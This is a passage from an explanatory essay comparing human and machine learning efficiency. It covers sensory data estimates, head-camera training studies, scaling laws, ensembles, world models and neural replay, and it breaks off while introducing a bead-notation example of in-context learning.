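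## Do the body and the senses supply the missing data?

Words are a small part of what a child takes in, because children also see, hear and touch the things people talk about. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that a young child has received more data than a large language model, if we count vision. If he is right, people may not be especially data-efficient.

### The information in the optic nerve

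LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, put a language model's training text at 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each, or 20 trillion bytes. A person's two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them, and he assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years, or 57.6 million seconds. The child's total is therefore

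2 million × 10 × 57.6 million ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

which is about 57 times the text (LeCun rounds it to 50). At that rate, a baby's eyes overtake the language model in under 300 hours.

Ten bytes is 80 bits, far too much for one fibre. Koch, McLean and colleagues, in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, recorded from guinea pig retinas while showing them moving natural scenes. The ganglion cells, whose long fibres make up the optic nerve, each averaged between 6 and 13 bits a second, depending on the type of cell. The whole guinea pig retina sends roughly 875,000 bits a second, according to Live Science. A human retina has ten times as many ganglion cells, so it would send about 10 million if our cells carry about as much as a guinea pig's. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* lists other measurements, from about 2 bits a second in rabbit cells responding to flashing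 spots to 21 in some guinea pig cells.

An essay in the online debate with Byrnes repeats LeCun's calculation with 10 bits a second per fibre. It assumes a million fibres for one eye and adds 20 per cent for the other, since both eyes see nearly the same scene. At that rate, a twelve-year-old's eyes have sent 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits to the brain over 200 million waking seconds. The essay compares this with 40 trillion tokens of text, about the size of the largest published training sets. It counts 4 bits per token instead of 16, because a token is about four letters long and English is predictable enough to compress to about one bit a letter. The text then contains 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, and the child has received about 15 times as much. The same method gives a ratio of about 4 for a four-year-old. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives a range of 1.0 to 1.5 bits a letter for English, and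 the higher value would lower the twelve-year-old's ratio to 10.

LeCun has since lowered his estimate. In July 2026, The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reported his new estimate that a four-year-old has seen about 10¹⁴ bytes of data, roughly as much as all the text on the internet. His original calculation gives that result if each fibre carries one byte a second instead of ten.

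### Why bytes are a poor measure of experience

Information rates can also be measured at points other than the optic nerve. According to *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, estimates that the cones in one eye pick up about 1.6 billion bits a second. *The restless brain* estimates that only about 10,000 bits a second reach the input layer of the visual cortex. Zheng and Meister also estimate that people use about 10 bits a second in typing, reading and most other tasks. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this last figure counts only differences that change the outcome, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard.

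| Where we count | Bits per second | Total by age twelve | Compared with 40 trillion tokens of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones of one eye | 1.6 billion | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ bits | 2,000 times as much |
| Optic nerves, at LeCun's 2024 rate | 160 million | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ bits | 200 times as much |
| Optic nerves, at measured rates | 12 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits | 15 times as much |
| Input to the visual cortex | 10,000 | 2 × 10¹² bits | One 80th |
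| Choices in behaviour | 10 | 2 × 10⁹ bits | One 80,000th |

The child's data can be much larger than the model's or negligible in comparison, depending on which row is used. The optic nerve is a reasonable choice because everything the brain learns by sight passes through it, but the ratio of 15 still doesn't measure useful information.

Most of what a child sees is redundant. The kitchen looks much the same today as it did yesterday, yet every second spent looking at it adds 12 million bits to the total. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) records LeCun's reply that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. In this kind of training, a network learns by predicting a hidden part of its input from the rest, which is possible only if the parts are related. Nobody could learn anything from a screen of random dots, although it contains more information than any photograph of the same size. LeCun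 is right, but his point undermines his ratio. If redundancy makes data useful, more bits needn't mean more to learn. Once a child has learned how the kitchen looks, another hour of looking at it teaches very little.

A lot of the remaining detail is too unpredictable to learn from. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he expected networks to learn how the world works by predicting video, but this has proved much harder than predicting text. A network can give a probability to every word that might come next, but it can't do the same for every possible next frame. He now favours networks that predict a simplified description of the scene and leave out details such as the exact movement of each leaf. Those networks would therefore discard much of the data in his comparison.

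### People born blind or deafblind

Byrnes points out that people born blind don't learn far more slowly than sighted people, as they should if a huge stream of visual data were what made people learn quickly. In his view, they and deafblind people are about as capable as anyone else, except at tasks that directly require the missing sense. He recalls, without having checked, that vision makes up more than 99 per cent of the data going to the brain. If so, a blind twelve-year-old has received about a hundredth as much data as a sighted one, which is less than a sixth of the information in 40 trillion tokens of text.

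Blind children learn a good deal about sight. In 1985 Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described Kelli, a blind four-year-old who knew that objects have colours and that only eyes can perceive them. Blind adults also largely agree with sighted adults about which colours are similar. Colours can't be heard or felt, so blind people must learn most of this from what others say, and a few sentences can apparently replace a lot of visual experience.

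This is strong evidence that the volume of visual data doesn't explain human learning, but it doesn't show that people could learn without rich sensory experience. LeCun answers that blind children get their data through touch, according to IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*. One guess, in the essay that redid his calculation, is that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of where one's limbs are together carry about as much data as vision. A blind child would then lose about half of the total, rather than 99 per cent. If so, Byrnes's argument is much weaker, but LeCun would still have to explain why a child with half the data learns about as well as a sighted one.

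Deafblind people lose more, but their histories are harder to interpret. Helen Keller could see and hear until she was 19 months old. Marie Heurtin, a French girl born deafblind in 1885, had no language until she was ten, when a nun began teaching her with signs made in her hand. She later learned to read braille. Both girls depended on intensive teaching by someone who already had a language, and counts of sensory data don't include that teaching. Many children born deafblind also have other disabilities, so slow progress may not be due to a lack of data.

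Early in life, less visual data may even be better. Newborns have blurred vision. In *From Degraded Inputs to Robust Sensory Cognition*, Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues propose that the blur acts as an inductive bias by encouraging the child to use the whole image instead of its fine details. Their evidence comes from children who were born blind and gained their sight later, so they skipped the blurred stage.

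### Networks that see what a baby saw

A more direct test is to give a network some of what a child sees and hears. Researchers have collected hundreds of hours of video from cameras on babies' heads. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) estimates that SAYCam, a collection from three children, amounts to about a week of visual experience, and that a two-and-a-half-year-old has had roughly a hundred times more.

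Early results suggested that more video alone would not be enough. *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (2021) estimated that the best methods of the time would need between a million and a billion years of natural video to recognise objects in photographs as well as people do. The longest training video was 54 days, so even the lower estimate extrapolates by a factor of almost seven million and could easily be far off. But it would have to be hundreds of thousands of times too high for the few years of experience a child has to be enough.

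Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) had more success with a narrower task. They used about 60 hours of video from Sam, an Australian boy who wore a camera on and off from the age of six months until just after his second birthday. Their network learned to match each video frame with the words spoken at the time. It trained on about 600,000 frames and 37,500 utterances, according to Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words*. The researchers then gave the network a word, such as "crib" or "ball", and four pictures. It chose the right picture 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

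The network learned these words from footage of only about 1 per cent of Sam's waking hours, according to Science News' *How do babies learn words?*. Some of its mistakes came from this narrow experience. It confused "hand" with "sand" because most of the pictures that went with "hand" came from the beach. It also had trouble with verbs, because Sam's camera recorded mostly shaking when he ran. Evan Kidd, a psycholinguist who was not involved, called the results "existence proofs". They show that a learner can get started on words without specialised innate knowledge, but not that children do it this way.

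Later work has been less encouraging. The BabyVLM project (2025) rewrote the captions of ordinary images in the simple language that adults use with children. Networks trained on these did better on the project's tests than networks trained on SAYCam alone. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of network on 863 hours of video from 31 children, about fourteen times as much as Vong had. One kind matches pictures with words, as Vong's did, and the other writes captions. The researchers tested each network with words from its own training material. The network had to choose which of two options fitted a word or sentence, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

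| Training material | How well words fit pictures, from 0 to 1 | Matching network | Captioning network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babies' head-camera video | 0.01 to 0.06 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' head-camera video | 0.02 to 0.04 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional video | 0.19 to 0.42 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Photographs with captions | 0.92 to 0.97 | 66.5% | 61.9% |
| The same photographs, three quarters of the captions shuffled | | 61.2% | 50.9% |
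| The same photographs, all the captions shuffled | | 48.8% | 49.4% |

Networks trained on enormous collections from the web scored between 79 and 93 per cent.

Lin and colleagues measured how well words fitted pictures by using an existing network to rate how similar each picture was to its accompanying words and to words taken at random from elsewhere. In the babies' video, the two sets of ratings were almost the same, which gives a score near zero. For example, a parent may say "put your shoes on" while the child is looking at the cat.

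The four collections were of similar size, so the amount of data can't explain why captions worked so much better. A likely reason is that words and pictures are poorly matched in the babies' video. But the matching network still scored 61 per cent when three quarters of the captions were shuffled. Either the video is much worse matched than those shuffled captions, as the similarity scores suggest, or it is also hard to learn from for other reasons, such as blurred and badly framed pictures.

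Vong's network got about half of the way from guessing to a perfect score. On the newer test, the best network trained on babies' video got about 7 per cent of the way. But the tests are very different. Vong's used common nouns and pictures from Sam's own camera, while the newer one also covers rare words, adjectives and grammar, and includes cartoons.

Visual input did not improve the networks' language scores either. A network trained only on the transcripts of the babies' video scored 72.4 per cent on tests of grammar and word use, and adding the pictures lowered this to 71.4. The captioning network's language score also fell, from 58.8 to 54.6.

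The babies' video amounts to only about 5 per cent of the 16,000 hours that a four-year-old has been awake, and more of it might help. But Lin and colleagues are probably right that the bigger problem is how the networks learn. A baby can follow a parent's gaze, and can connect a word with something it saw a minute ago or is about to pick up. These networks mostly had to connect words with whatever was in view at that moment. So extra sensory data can explain a child's efficiency only if the child also has a way of using the data that these networks lack.

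### Moving and choosing

Head-camera video also leaves out the child's control over what it sees. A famous experiment with kittens suggests that this matters.

For *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963), Richard Held and Alan Hein raised most of their kittens in darkness until they were 8 to 12 weeks old. Then, for three hours a day, they put the kittens in a striped cylinder in pairs, with each pair joined by a bar that turned on a central pivot. One kitten wore a harness and could walk around. The other sat in a small gondola, which the bar moved whenever the first kitten moved. Both therefore saw much the same moving stripes, but only the walking kitten caused the movement.

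After several days, the kittens that walked put out their paws when an experimenter lowered them towards a surface, blinked at approaching objects and avoided an apparent drop. The kittens that were carried did none of these things. They had received nearly the same visual data but had not learned to use it to guide their own movements.

The passengers recovered within about two days of moving freely in a lit room, so they could still see but had missed a particular kind of practice. The experiment tested how sight guides movement, and other abilities may not require the learner to act, since the networks in the chick experiments learned from a programmed agent's recordings. But the agent's movements made those images varied, and *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) argues that newborn animals create much of their own visual variety by moving around.

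Acting therefore has two benefits that are easy to confuse. It shows an animal what its own movements do, which the passenger kittens couldn't learn. It also lets the animal choose its data, but this doesn't explain the difference between the kittens, because the passenger saw what the walker chose.

A learner that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose it has to find the point on a line where "no" changes to "yes", to within one part in 1,024. If it can ask about any point, it can halve the remaining interval each time and finish in ten questions. If the points arrive at random, it will need about 2,000, because nearly all will fall where it already knows the answer. Few real problems can be halved this way, but a learner that can tell what it doesn't know will usually waste less experience than one that can't.

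LeCun describes curiosity in much the same way, as choosing actions whose outcome one can't yet predict. His example is a baby of about eight months who sits in a high chair, throws one toy after another on the floor and watches them fall. By ten months, a helium balloon fascinates the baby because it breaks the rule that things fall.

The psychologist Caroline Rowland and her colleagues apply similar ideas to language in *Constructing language: A framework for explaining acquisition* (2025). According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' summary, *Brains over Bots* (2025), they propose that the speed of children's learning depends less on how much information they receive than on how they learn from it. Children combine several senses, and they find new ways to get information as they learn to crawl, point and take part in conversation. For example, a child who points at a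 dog may prompt an adult to say "dog" while both are looking at it. The child's pointing has then produced a close match between a word and an object, which is rare in head-camera video.

The framework is plausible and would explain why networks do badly with footage that children seem to learn from easily. But it brings together evidence from many fields rather than measuring how much data pointing or exploring saves. The small gains from interaction in the BabyLM Challenge don't settle the question either. A better test would compare a network that chooses where to look and what to ask about with a second network that receives the same pictures and words without choosing them, like the kitten in the gondola.

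### Robots that learn from human video

Robots can gain something from the experience of other bodies. In *EWAM*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a network that takes an instruction and a camera image, predicts the next few moments of video and determines how a robot should move. They pretrained one version on about 2,084 hours of video recorded from people's own viewpoint and another on recordings of robots. They then trained both versions on a pouring task, using the same 60 recordings of a remotely controlled robot and 30 of people.

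The version pretrained on human video succeeded in 6 out of 10 trials on a real robot, and the other in 4 out of 10, a difference that could easily be luck. A third version, pretrained on robot data and then trained on 90 robot recordings and no human ones, succeeded in 7 out of 10, so the experiment doesn't show that human video is better than robot data.

A larger test in simulation gives better evidence. Wang and colleagues trained the network on 50 tasks with four types of robot and tested it on a fifth type. Its best success rate was 40.1 per cent without pretraining on human video and 66.9 per cent with it. In another experiment on the real robot, they used a network with no pretraining of either kind and changed the tablecloth and cups. Adding 1,000 human recordings to 60 robot recordings raised success from 1 trial in 10 to 6 in 10. Adding 30 human recordings raised it to 2 in 10,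 as did adding 30 more robot recordings, though with so few trials this comparison is rough.

These recordings contain much more than a baby's head camera picks up. They include people's wrist positions, which the researchers converted into movements a robot arm could copy, so the network could connect each action with its result. The people recorded also already knew how to pour. A baby watching an adult pour sees the same skill, but has to work out which movements of its own arm would do the same thing.

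## Can more computation stand in for data?

Most of the networks that learned from a child's words or pictures were small. Making a network larger, or training it for longer on the same data, uses more computation but no new data. If computation can replace data, people may learn from so little data because their brains are very large and keep processing past experience.

### The most that size could save

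In 2022 DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their losses. This is the Chinchilla scaling law, named after the model that DeepMind built with its help:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters on the right are constants. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict every word. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little text. DeepMind estimated a at 0.34 and b at 0.28.

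The law implies a limit on how much text a bigger model can save. Start with a compute-optimal model, meaning one whose developers split a fixed amount of computation between parameters and tokens in the way that gives the lowest loss. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so 1 per cent more parameters means about 1 per cent fewer tokens. The extra parameters shrink the parameter penalty by 0.34 per cent, and the missing tokens raise the data penalty by 0.28 per cent. At the best split these changes cancel out, so

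a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The parameter penalty is therefore b/a times the data penalty, and together they come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. In an infinitely large model the parameter penalty disappears, so the data penalty can grow to that whole total before the loss gets any worse. If D′ is the smaller number of tokens at which this happens, then

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The 2022 constants give an answer of about 8.5. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the original fit in 2024, which lowers the answer to about 7. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted the same law to their own models and got rather different exponents, 0.283 and 0.435, but these also give 8.5.

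In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel rounds the figure to ten and uses it to argue against the claim that the brain needs little data because it is big. He counts 100 trillion synapses in the brait against roughly 5 trillion parameters in a leading model, which makes the brain 20 times larger if one synapse equals one parameter. Under the 2022 law, making a compute-optimal model 20 times larger would cut the text it needs by a factor of only about 4.5. But the gap in language data is a factor of hundreds or low thousands, even after a generous allowance for what people see and hear.

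Patel adds that other constants wouldn't change this conclusion, and he is nearly right. The saving can't exceed e^(1/a) however small b is, and that limit is about 19 when a is 0.34. With b at 0.28, a thousandfold saving would require a value of about 0.05 for a, far below any of these estimates.

The limit is higher for a model that is small relative to its training data. Developers often train such models because they are cheap to run. Kim and colleagues mention models trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the 20 that the Chinchilla study recommended. By the same reasoning, an infinitely large model could match one of these with about 1/140 of the text.

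This may matter for self-driving cars. The essay that Byrnes was answering estimates that Tesla's onboard computer has room for about 32 billion parameters, several thousand times fewer than the brain's synapses, and argues that this small size is probably the main reason self-driving systems need so much data. If driving followed the same law as text, size could explain a good part of the 80- to 3,700-fold difference in data between the fleets and a teenager. But the law's constants come from text, and those for driving may be quite different.

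### Does the law apply to a brain?

The law adds a penalty for limited parameters to a penalty for limited text, which assumes that more parameters help equally however little text there is. DeepMind fitted it to models that mostly had more tokens than parameters. A person who has taken in 200 million tokens of language by adulthood has about 500,000 synapses per token. No experiment has come near that ratio with parameters in place of synapses, and the highest that Kim and colleagues tested was seven parameters per token.

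Even those models did not follow the law, which implies that a larger network always does better. Trained with a standard recipe on 200 million tokens, a network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The larger network had overfitted, meaning that it had memorised its training text at the expense of predicting new text.

Kim and colleagues fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. For the largest networks, the best setting was about 30 times the usual one. Loss then fell steadily as the networks grew, and much faster than the 2022 law predicts, with an exponent of 1.02 instead of 0.34. This gives little support to the brain-size explanation, because the loss was approaching a floor of 3.43 and was already within about 0.04 of it at 1.4 billion parameters. By this fit, an infinitely large network would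 need 2.29 times less text than the standard recipe, compared with 2.09 times less for the 1.4-billion-parameter network. So the additive form is wrong where data are scarce, but correcting it makes size look less useful, at least for networks of this kind.

Counting one parameter per synapse is also little more than a guess. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues found that they needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single neuron from the cortex. On that evidence, a synapse could correspond to many parameters. But nobody has counted how many neurons it takes to imitate an artificial network, and much of what a neuron does may be irrelevant to its function. Byrnes compares a neuron to a transistor, which engineers model with 22 parameters even though a computer only depends on whether it is on or off.

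Byrnes finds "brains are like insanely huge language models" a coherent story but doesn't believe it, because the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer and brains keep learning throughout life. Mice are also evidence against it. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so even with 10,000 connections per neuron it would have 700 billion synapses, well below the parameter count of the largest language models. Yet mice learned the route through a labyrinth from about ten rewards. Size could still be part of the reason they beat the small networks that researchers usually train on such tasks.

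### Going over the same text again

A developer who runs out of text can train on it again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* treats this as the remaining option when natural language is scarce and computation is not. To measure the value of repeated text, Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained networks for between one and sixteen epochs and compared them with networks of the same size trained only on fresh text. Suppose a network trains on a billion tokens four times and performs as well as one trained once on 3 billion different tokens. The three repeat passes, 3 billion tokens in total, helped as much as 2 billion fresh tokens would have, so each repeated token was worth two thirds of a fresh one.

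Measured this way, a token in the second epoch was worth 87 to 102 per cent of a fresh one. The average value of all the repeats fell to half after about five epochs when a network processed 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten when it processed 300. Too many repeats did harm, and about a quarter of the repeated runs that could be checked ended up worse than a single pass through the same text.

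Larger networks tolerated less repetition. With the amount of text fixed, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a network with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. This pattern in ordinary networks complicates explanations of human learning that rely on both the size of the brain and how often it goes over old experience.

The timing of the repeats also mattered. When Chai and Xiong split the text into pieces and repeated each piece several times before moving on, the loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when they spread the repeats out. That is a large difference, since a letter of English carries only about 1 to 1.5 bits.

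Qin and colleagues found that the total value of repeating training data levels off. By their formula, a network with 600 million parameters and 20 fresh tokens per parameter can get at most about five times the value of a single pass, however long it trains. If the formula holds for a network with 7 billion parameters, the limit falls to about two and a half times. They also had another model paraphrase each document up to 16 times. Training on the paraphrases worked better than plain repetition for the smallest networks but worse for those with more than about 190 million parameters.

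### Many networks instead of one

Extra computation helps more when it is used to train several networks instead of one. An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same data, whose predictions are averaged. Each network starts from different random weights and processes the text in a different order, so the networks make somewhat different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them. Kim and colleagues also cite a theory that a single network tends to learn only one of several useful clues in its data, while different members of an ensemble learn different ones.

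In experiments, three networks of 300 million parameters each did better together than the estimated limit for a single network of any size. The best ensemble trained, five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, needed 3.75 times less text than the standard recipe, compared with an extrapolated figure of 5.17.

Running an ensemble takes a lot of computation, but distillation can compress it. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight networks to generate new text, then trained one small network on both this and the original text. The small network kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage. A new network trained with text from a single network of the same size and design could even outperform that network, although the generated text contained no information from outside the original 200 million tokens. One proposed explanation is that the new network combines what it learns from the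 first with what it would have learned from its own random starting weights, like a small ensemble.

Other researchers have taken this further in a contest set up by the company Q Labs. According to Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text and compete for the lowest loss on unseen text. In the unlimited track, they can use almost as much computation as they like. In March 2026, an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, which Q Labs announced as a tenfold gain in data efficiency.

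*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, June 2026) reported a 12.9-fold gain in data efficiency. The paper starts from Solomonoff induction, an idealised learner that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Such a learner needs very little data unless what it is learning is very complicated, but it needs infinite computation. An ensemble crudely approximates it by using a few trained networks in place of all possible programs.

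Training every member of an ensemble from scratch is wasteful, so q0 collects many from each training run. Every two epochs, it lowers the learning rate (the size of each change to the network's weights) to let the network settle into a good solution. It saves a copy, then raises the rate again to push the network towards a different solution. After the first few copies, each new one also learns to match the previous copy's probabilities for every possible next token, another form of distillation. q0 then uses a small amount of held-out text to decide how much each copy should count. It often favours copies that are mediocre alone but correct the others' mistakes.

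These figures depend heavily on the baseline. Kim and colleagues compared their networks with a recipe whose size and number of epochs they had already tuned. The baseline for the Slowrun figures is nanochat, a simple open-source recipe, using its results on 100 million to 2 billion tokens. We can use the same results to score the other entries.

| Method | Tokens of text | Compared with | Times less data |
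|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, one network | 200 million | Standard recipe with tuned size and epochs | 2.1 |
| Kim and colleagues, five networks | 200 million | The same | 3.75 |
| Kim and colleagues, unlimited networks of unlimited size | 200 million | The same | 5.17 (extrapolated) |
| First Slowrun entry, one network, February 2026 | 100 million | nanochat | 3.9 |
| Slowrun record, March 2026 | 100 million | nanochat | 10 |
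| Slowrun record, April 2026 | 100 million | nanochat | 12.1 |
| q0, June 2026 | 100 million | nanochat | 12.9 |

The first Slowrun entry, a single network with strong weight decay, was already 3.9 times as data-efficient as nanochat. Mandal and colleagues also trained a plain ensemble of eight networks, without q0's new methods, and it was about 10 times as data-efficient. The new methods therefore improved data efficiency by a factor of about 1.3 over the plain ensemble. q0's advantage over nanochat also holds on other tests. It scored as well on three sets of multiple-choice questions as nanochat would after training on 16 times as much text.

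Kim and colleagues' other figure, 17.5 times less data for mathematical text, also has a weak baseline. Eight networks trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 per cent on mathematics tests, against 39.2 for one network trained on 73 billion. But the single network used the original developers' settings. On the smaller dataset, updating the weights after smaller batches of examples had alone raised scores by almost 4 points.

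We can't multiply the saving from size by the saving from ensembles, because the Slowrun networks are already very large for their text, with 18 parameters per token in q0. The best measured gain is therefore a factor of about 13, far less than the factor of hundreds or thousands that separates people from language models. It also took an enormous amount of computation. To match a model trained on about 1.3 billion different tokens, the largest version of q0 made 960 passes through its text in total, or 96 billion tokens, which is about 80 repeated tokens for each fresh token saved.

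Besides ensembles, developers can use synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which is described in the essay that Byrnes was answering. This method finds pairs of similar documents in the training text and trains a model to write one from the other. The model then writes new documents, which go into another model's training text. On a question-answering test, this gave up to about 60 per cent of the improvement from having 20 times as much unique text. The method has worked with up to a trillion tokens of training, a much larger scale than Slowrun's.

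### Practising inside a world model

A learner that acts can also use computation to build a world model, which predicts what will happen after a given action, and then practise inside it. Dreamer 4, a 2025 system by Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap, learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft this way without playing the real game during training.

Dreamer 4 started with about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing the game. From the video and the players' mouse and keyboard actions, it learned a world model, which predicts what the screen will show next. The recordings also noted events such as picking up an item, which it used to learn which situations earn a reward. It then practised in scenes generated by the world model. Its policy, the part that chooses actions, picked an action, the world model generated the resulting scene, and the policy chose again.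 Reinforcement learning made the choices that led to higher predicted rewards more likely. According to the essay in the debate with Byrnes, Dreamer 4 did much better than earlier systems that had learned to imitate people from 100 times as much data.

Dreamer 4 learned most of what it could about the effects of actions from only 100 hours of video with a record of the players' key presses. It could learn how the game world behaves from video alone, and needed the key presses mainly to connect that knowledge to its own controls. But it still used 2,500 hours of human play in total, about a year's worth at seven hours a day.

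EfficientZero V2, by Shengjie Wang and colleagues (2024), starts with no recordings and learns by playing. It turns each screen into a short list of numbers, and its world model predicts how an action will change those numbers and what reward will follow. Before each move, it samples a few possible actions, predicts with its model where each might lead, drops the less promising ones, and uses its remaining computation on the rest. It then trains its policy to choose what this search recommended, so that the next search starts from better guesses. It also goes back to old experience and works out what it should have done, using its improved model, so it can learn from a single real move many times.

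The usual test allows 100,000 moves, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 Atari games. Scores are normalised so that random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1. EfficientZero V2 had a median of 1.29 and a mean of 2.43, and beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games. A few very high scores raise the mean, such as about 23,000 in Demon Attack, where the human scored 2,000.

In Private Eye, the player is a detective who has to search a large area for clues, and rewards are rare. The program scored 100, and the human scored about 70,000. People still beat every deep reinforcement-learning program in the comparison on nine of the games, most of which involve exploring a maze or waiting a long time for a reward. A program that has never found a reward has nothing to plan towards, however many futures it simulates, whereas a person who sees a detective and a city already has some idea of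 what to do.

Developers have tried to solve this problem with curiosity rewards. The program Never Give Up and its successor Agent57 get one bonus for reaching a situation unlike any earlier one in the same game, and another that fades as a situation becomes familiar over many games. Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a larger Atari collection, including some where ordinary programs hardly score. But it used vastly more than two hours of play, so this shows that curiosity can make a hard game learnable, not that it makes learning as quick as a person's. Other researchers have since added curiosity to DreamerV3, the predecessor of Dreamer 4, to choose which past experience it trains on again.

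These programs may also plan in steps that are too small. One participant in the debate pointed out that people think in chunks of very different lengths, such as "go to the airport" or "pick up the keys", while most of these world models predict the result of one small action at a time. Planning a trip as a series of finger movements would require a very large number of predictions, and errors would build up from one to the next.

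### Replay in the brain

Animals also seem to practise on past experience. The hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for forming many kinds of memory, contains cells that each become active when the animal is in a particular place. In 1994 the neuroscientists Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton found that cells active together while rats explored were active together again when the rats slept. Later recordings showed whole routes replayed in order, perhaps ten or twenty times faster than the rat had run them. Some replays ran backwards, and some covered routes the rat had never taken, which looks more like imagination than memory.

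Replay probably helps animals learn. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues trained rats in a maze and, while the rats rested afterwards, used brief electrical pulses to interrupt the bursts of activity in which replay occurs. The rats learned the maze more slowly. But Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues report that mice without a hippocampus learned mazes rapidly, as intact mice did, so hippocampal replay can't be essential to all fast learning.

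Byrnes doubts that replay helps explain human data efficiency, because someone going over yesterday's conversation or playing chess in their head isn't paying much attention to what is in front of them, so replay replaces new experience rather than adding to it. He makes a similar point about AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, which played about 40 million games against itself. If it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had played the rest inside a world model, Byrnes would find that interesting, but he would still want to know about the 40 million. He accepts that such methods are useful to an engineer with plenty of computation and little data.

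His argument works well against heavy repetition. A hundred million tokens is about 75 million words, roughly what a child hears in six years by Frank's upper estimate. Going over them 960 times, as q0 did, would take 6,000 years at that rate, or 300 years at twenty times the rate. If people learn well from so few words, they must do so in far fewer passes. The BabyLM organisers limited entrants to about ten passes for a similar reason.

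The argument is weaker for sleep, when an animal takes in little from its surroundings. A rat that replays a run in a tenth of a second also loses almost no time for new experience. So replay can add something, perhaps the equivalent of a few extra epochs, and in networks a second pass over the data is nearly as valuable as the first. Byrnes said he didn't find it plausible that unconscious simulation could run far faster than real life and supply much more than that. Nobody has measured how much a night of replay contributes to learning, so the question remains open.

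### Does the brain have a better learning rule?

The brain might also learn more from each experience because its way of changing synapses is better than backpropagation, the method networks use to learn their weights. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight contributed to it.

The brain almost certainly doesn't do exactly what backpropagation does. Backpropagation sends errors back through the same connection strengths that carried the signal forwards, but a synapse carries signals one way. Backpropagation also needs separate forward and backward phases and updates all the layers together, whereas neurons are active all the time and have no known equivalent of this shared schedule.

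Researchers have proposed several learning rules that a brain could follow more easily than backpropagation. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of its neighbour, and each synapse changes according to the local error. In equilibrium propagation, the network settles into a stable state, then a signal nudges its output towards the right answer and it settles again. Each synapse changes according to the local difference between the two states. Both rules need extra time for the network to settle, and some other rules need helper networks. So far, none matches backpropagation on large tasks.

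The essay in the debate with Byrnes concludes that a better learning rule is unlikely to be what networks lack. Brains have to work with slow, noisy cells that share little information, and computers don't, so a rule suited to brains should have no advantage on a computer. The essay also cites more than a decade of attempts to improve on Adam, a popular method for using the results of backpropagation to update the weights. Few have produced more than modest gains. One exception is Muon, which Q Labs found worked better than Adam's usual variant when training repeatedly on 100 million tokens. Muon is one of many improvements behind the Slowrun records, and nothing suggests that it reduces the data needed by a factor of hundreds.

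The poor results of the proposed learning rules are decent evidence against a simple replacement for backpropagation, but weaker evidence about the brain. The rules are guesses at what the brain does, and they may have done poorly only because the guesses are wrong. Most are also designed to get the same answer as backpropagation from local information, so we wouldn't expect them to learn from less data.

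A learner can also get much more from an experience while using the same rule for changing weights. EfficientZero V2 and q0 both use backpropagation, and their gains come from what they do with each example, such as imagining alternatives or comparing several explanations. Byrnes proposes an undiscovered algorithm of this kind that would plan with a world model. If he is right, studying single synapses may not reveal the difference, because it would depend on how the brain's learning systems work together.

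## How fast do trained models learn something new, and do they keep it?

People who learn to drive are "fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run", according to the author's reply to a comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. A language model has also had long training before anyone gives it a new task, so it is fairer to compare people and models on tasks that are new to both. A trained model can learn a new task from a few examples in its input, but it doesn't retain what it learned afterwards. A developer can make the learning last by changing the model's parameters, though this usually takes far more data.

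### A notation learned from three examples

Suppose someone invents a notation for rows of coloured beads and gives a language model these four lines to continue:

```
red 3 → red red red
red 2, blue 1 → red red blue
~ red 2, blue 1 → blue red red
~ green 1, red 2 →
```

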